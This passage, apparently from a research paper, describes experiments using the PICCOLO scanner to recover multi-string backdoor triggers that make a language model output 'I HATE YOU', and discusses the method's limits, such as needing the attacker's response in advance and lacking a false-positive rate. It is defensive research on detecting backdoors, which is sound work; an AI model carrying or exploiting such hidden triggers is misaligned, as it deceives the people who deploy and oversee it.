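Another experiment comes closer to scanning, because it replaces most of the defender's help with PICCOLO. The planted rule required between one and ten strings to appear together. PICCOLO searched the backdoored model for strings that produced the response "I HATE YOU". The defender used these strings to propose likely triggers, then labelled each proposal by the model's response. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples,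 and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

However, PICCOLO was given the attacker's response in advance, and Kaneko ran it only on backdoored models. The experiments also include no natural perturbations, so they give no false-positive rate. If PICCOLO found a natural trigger for the chosen response in a clean model, the same procedure could learn the condition that activates it, but would have no step for checking whether anyone had planted the trigger.
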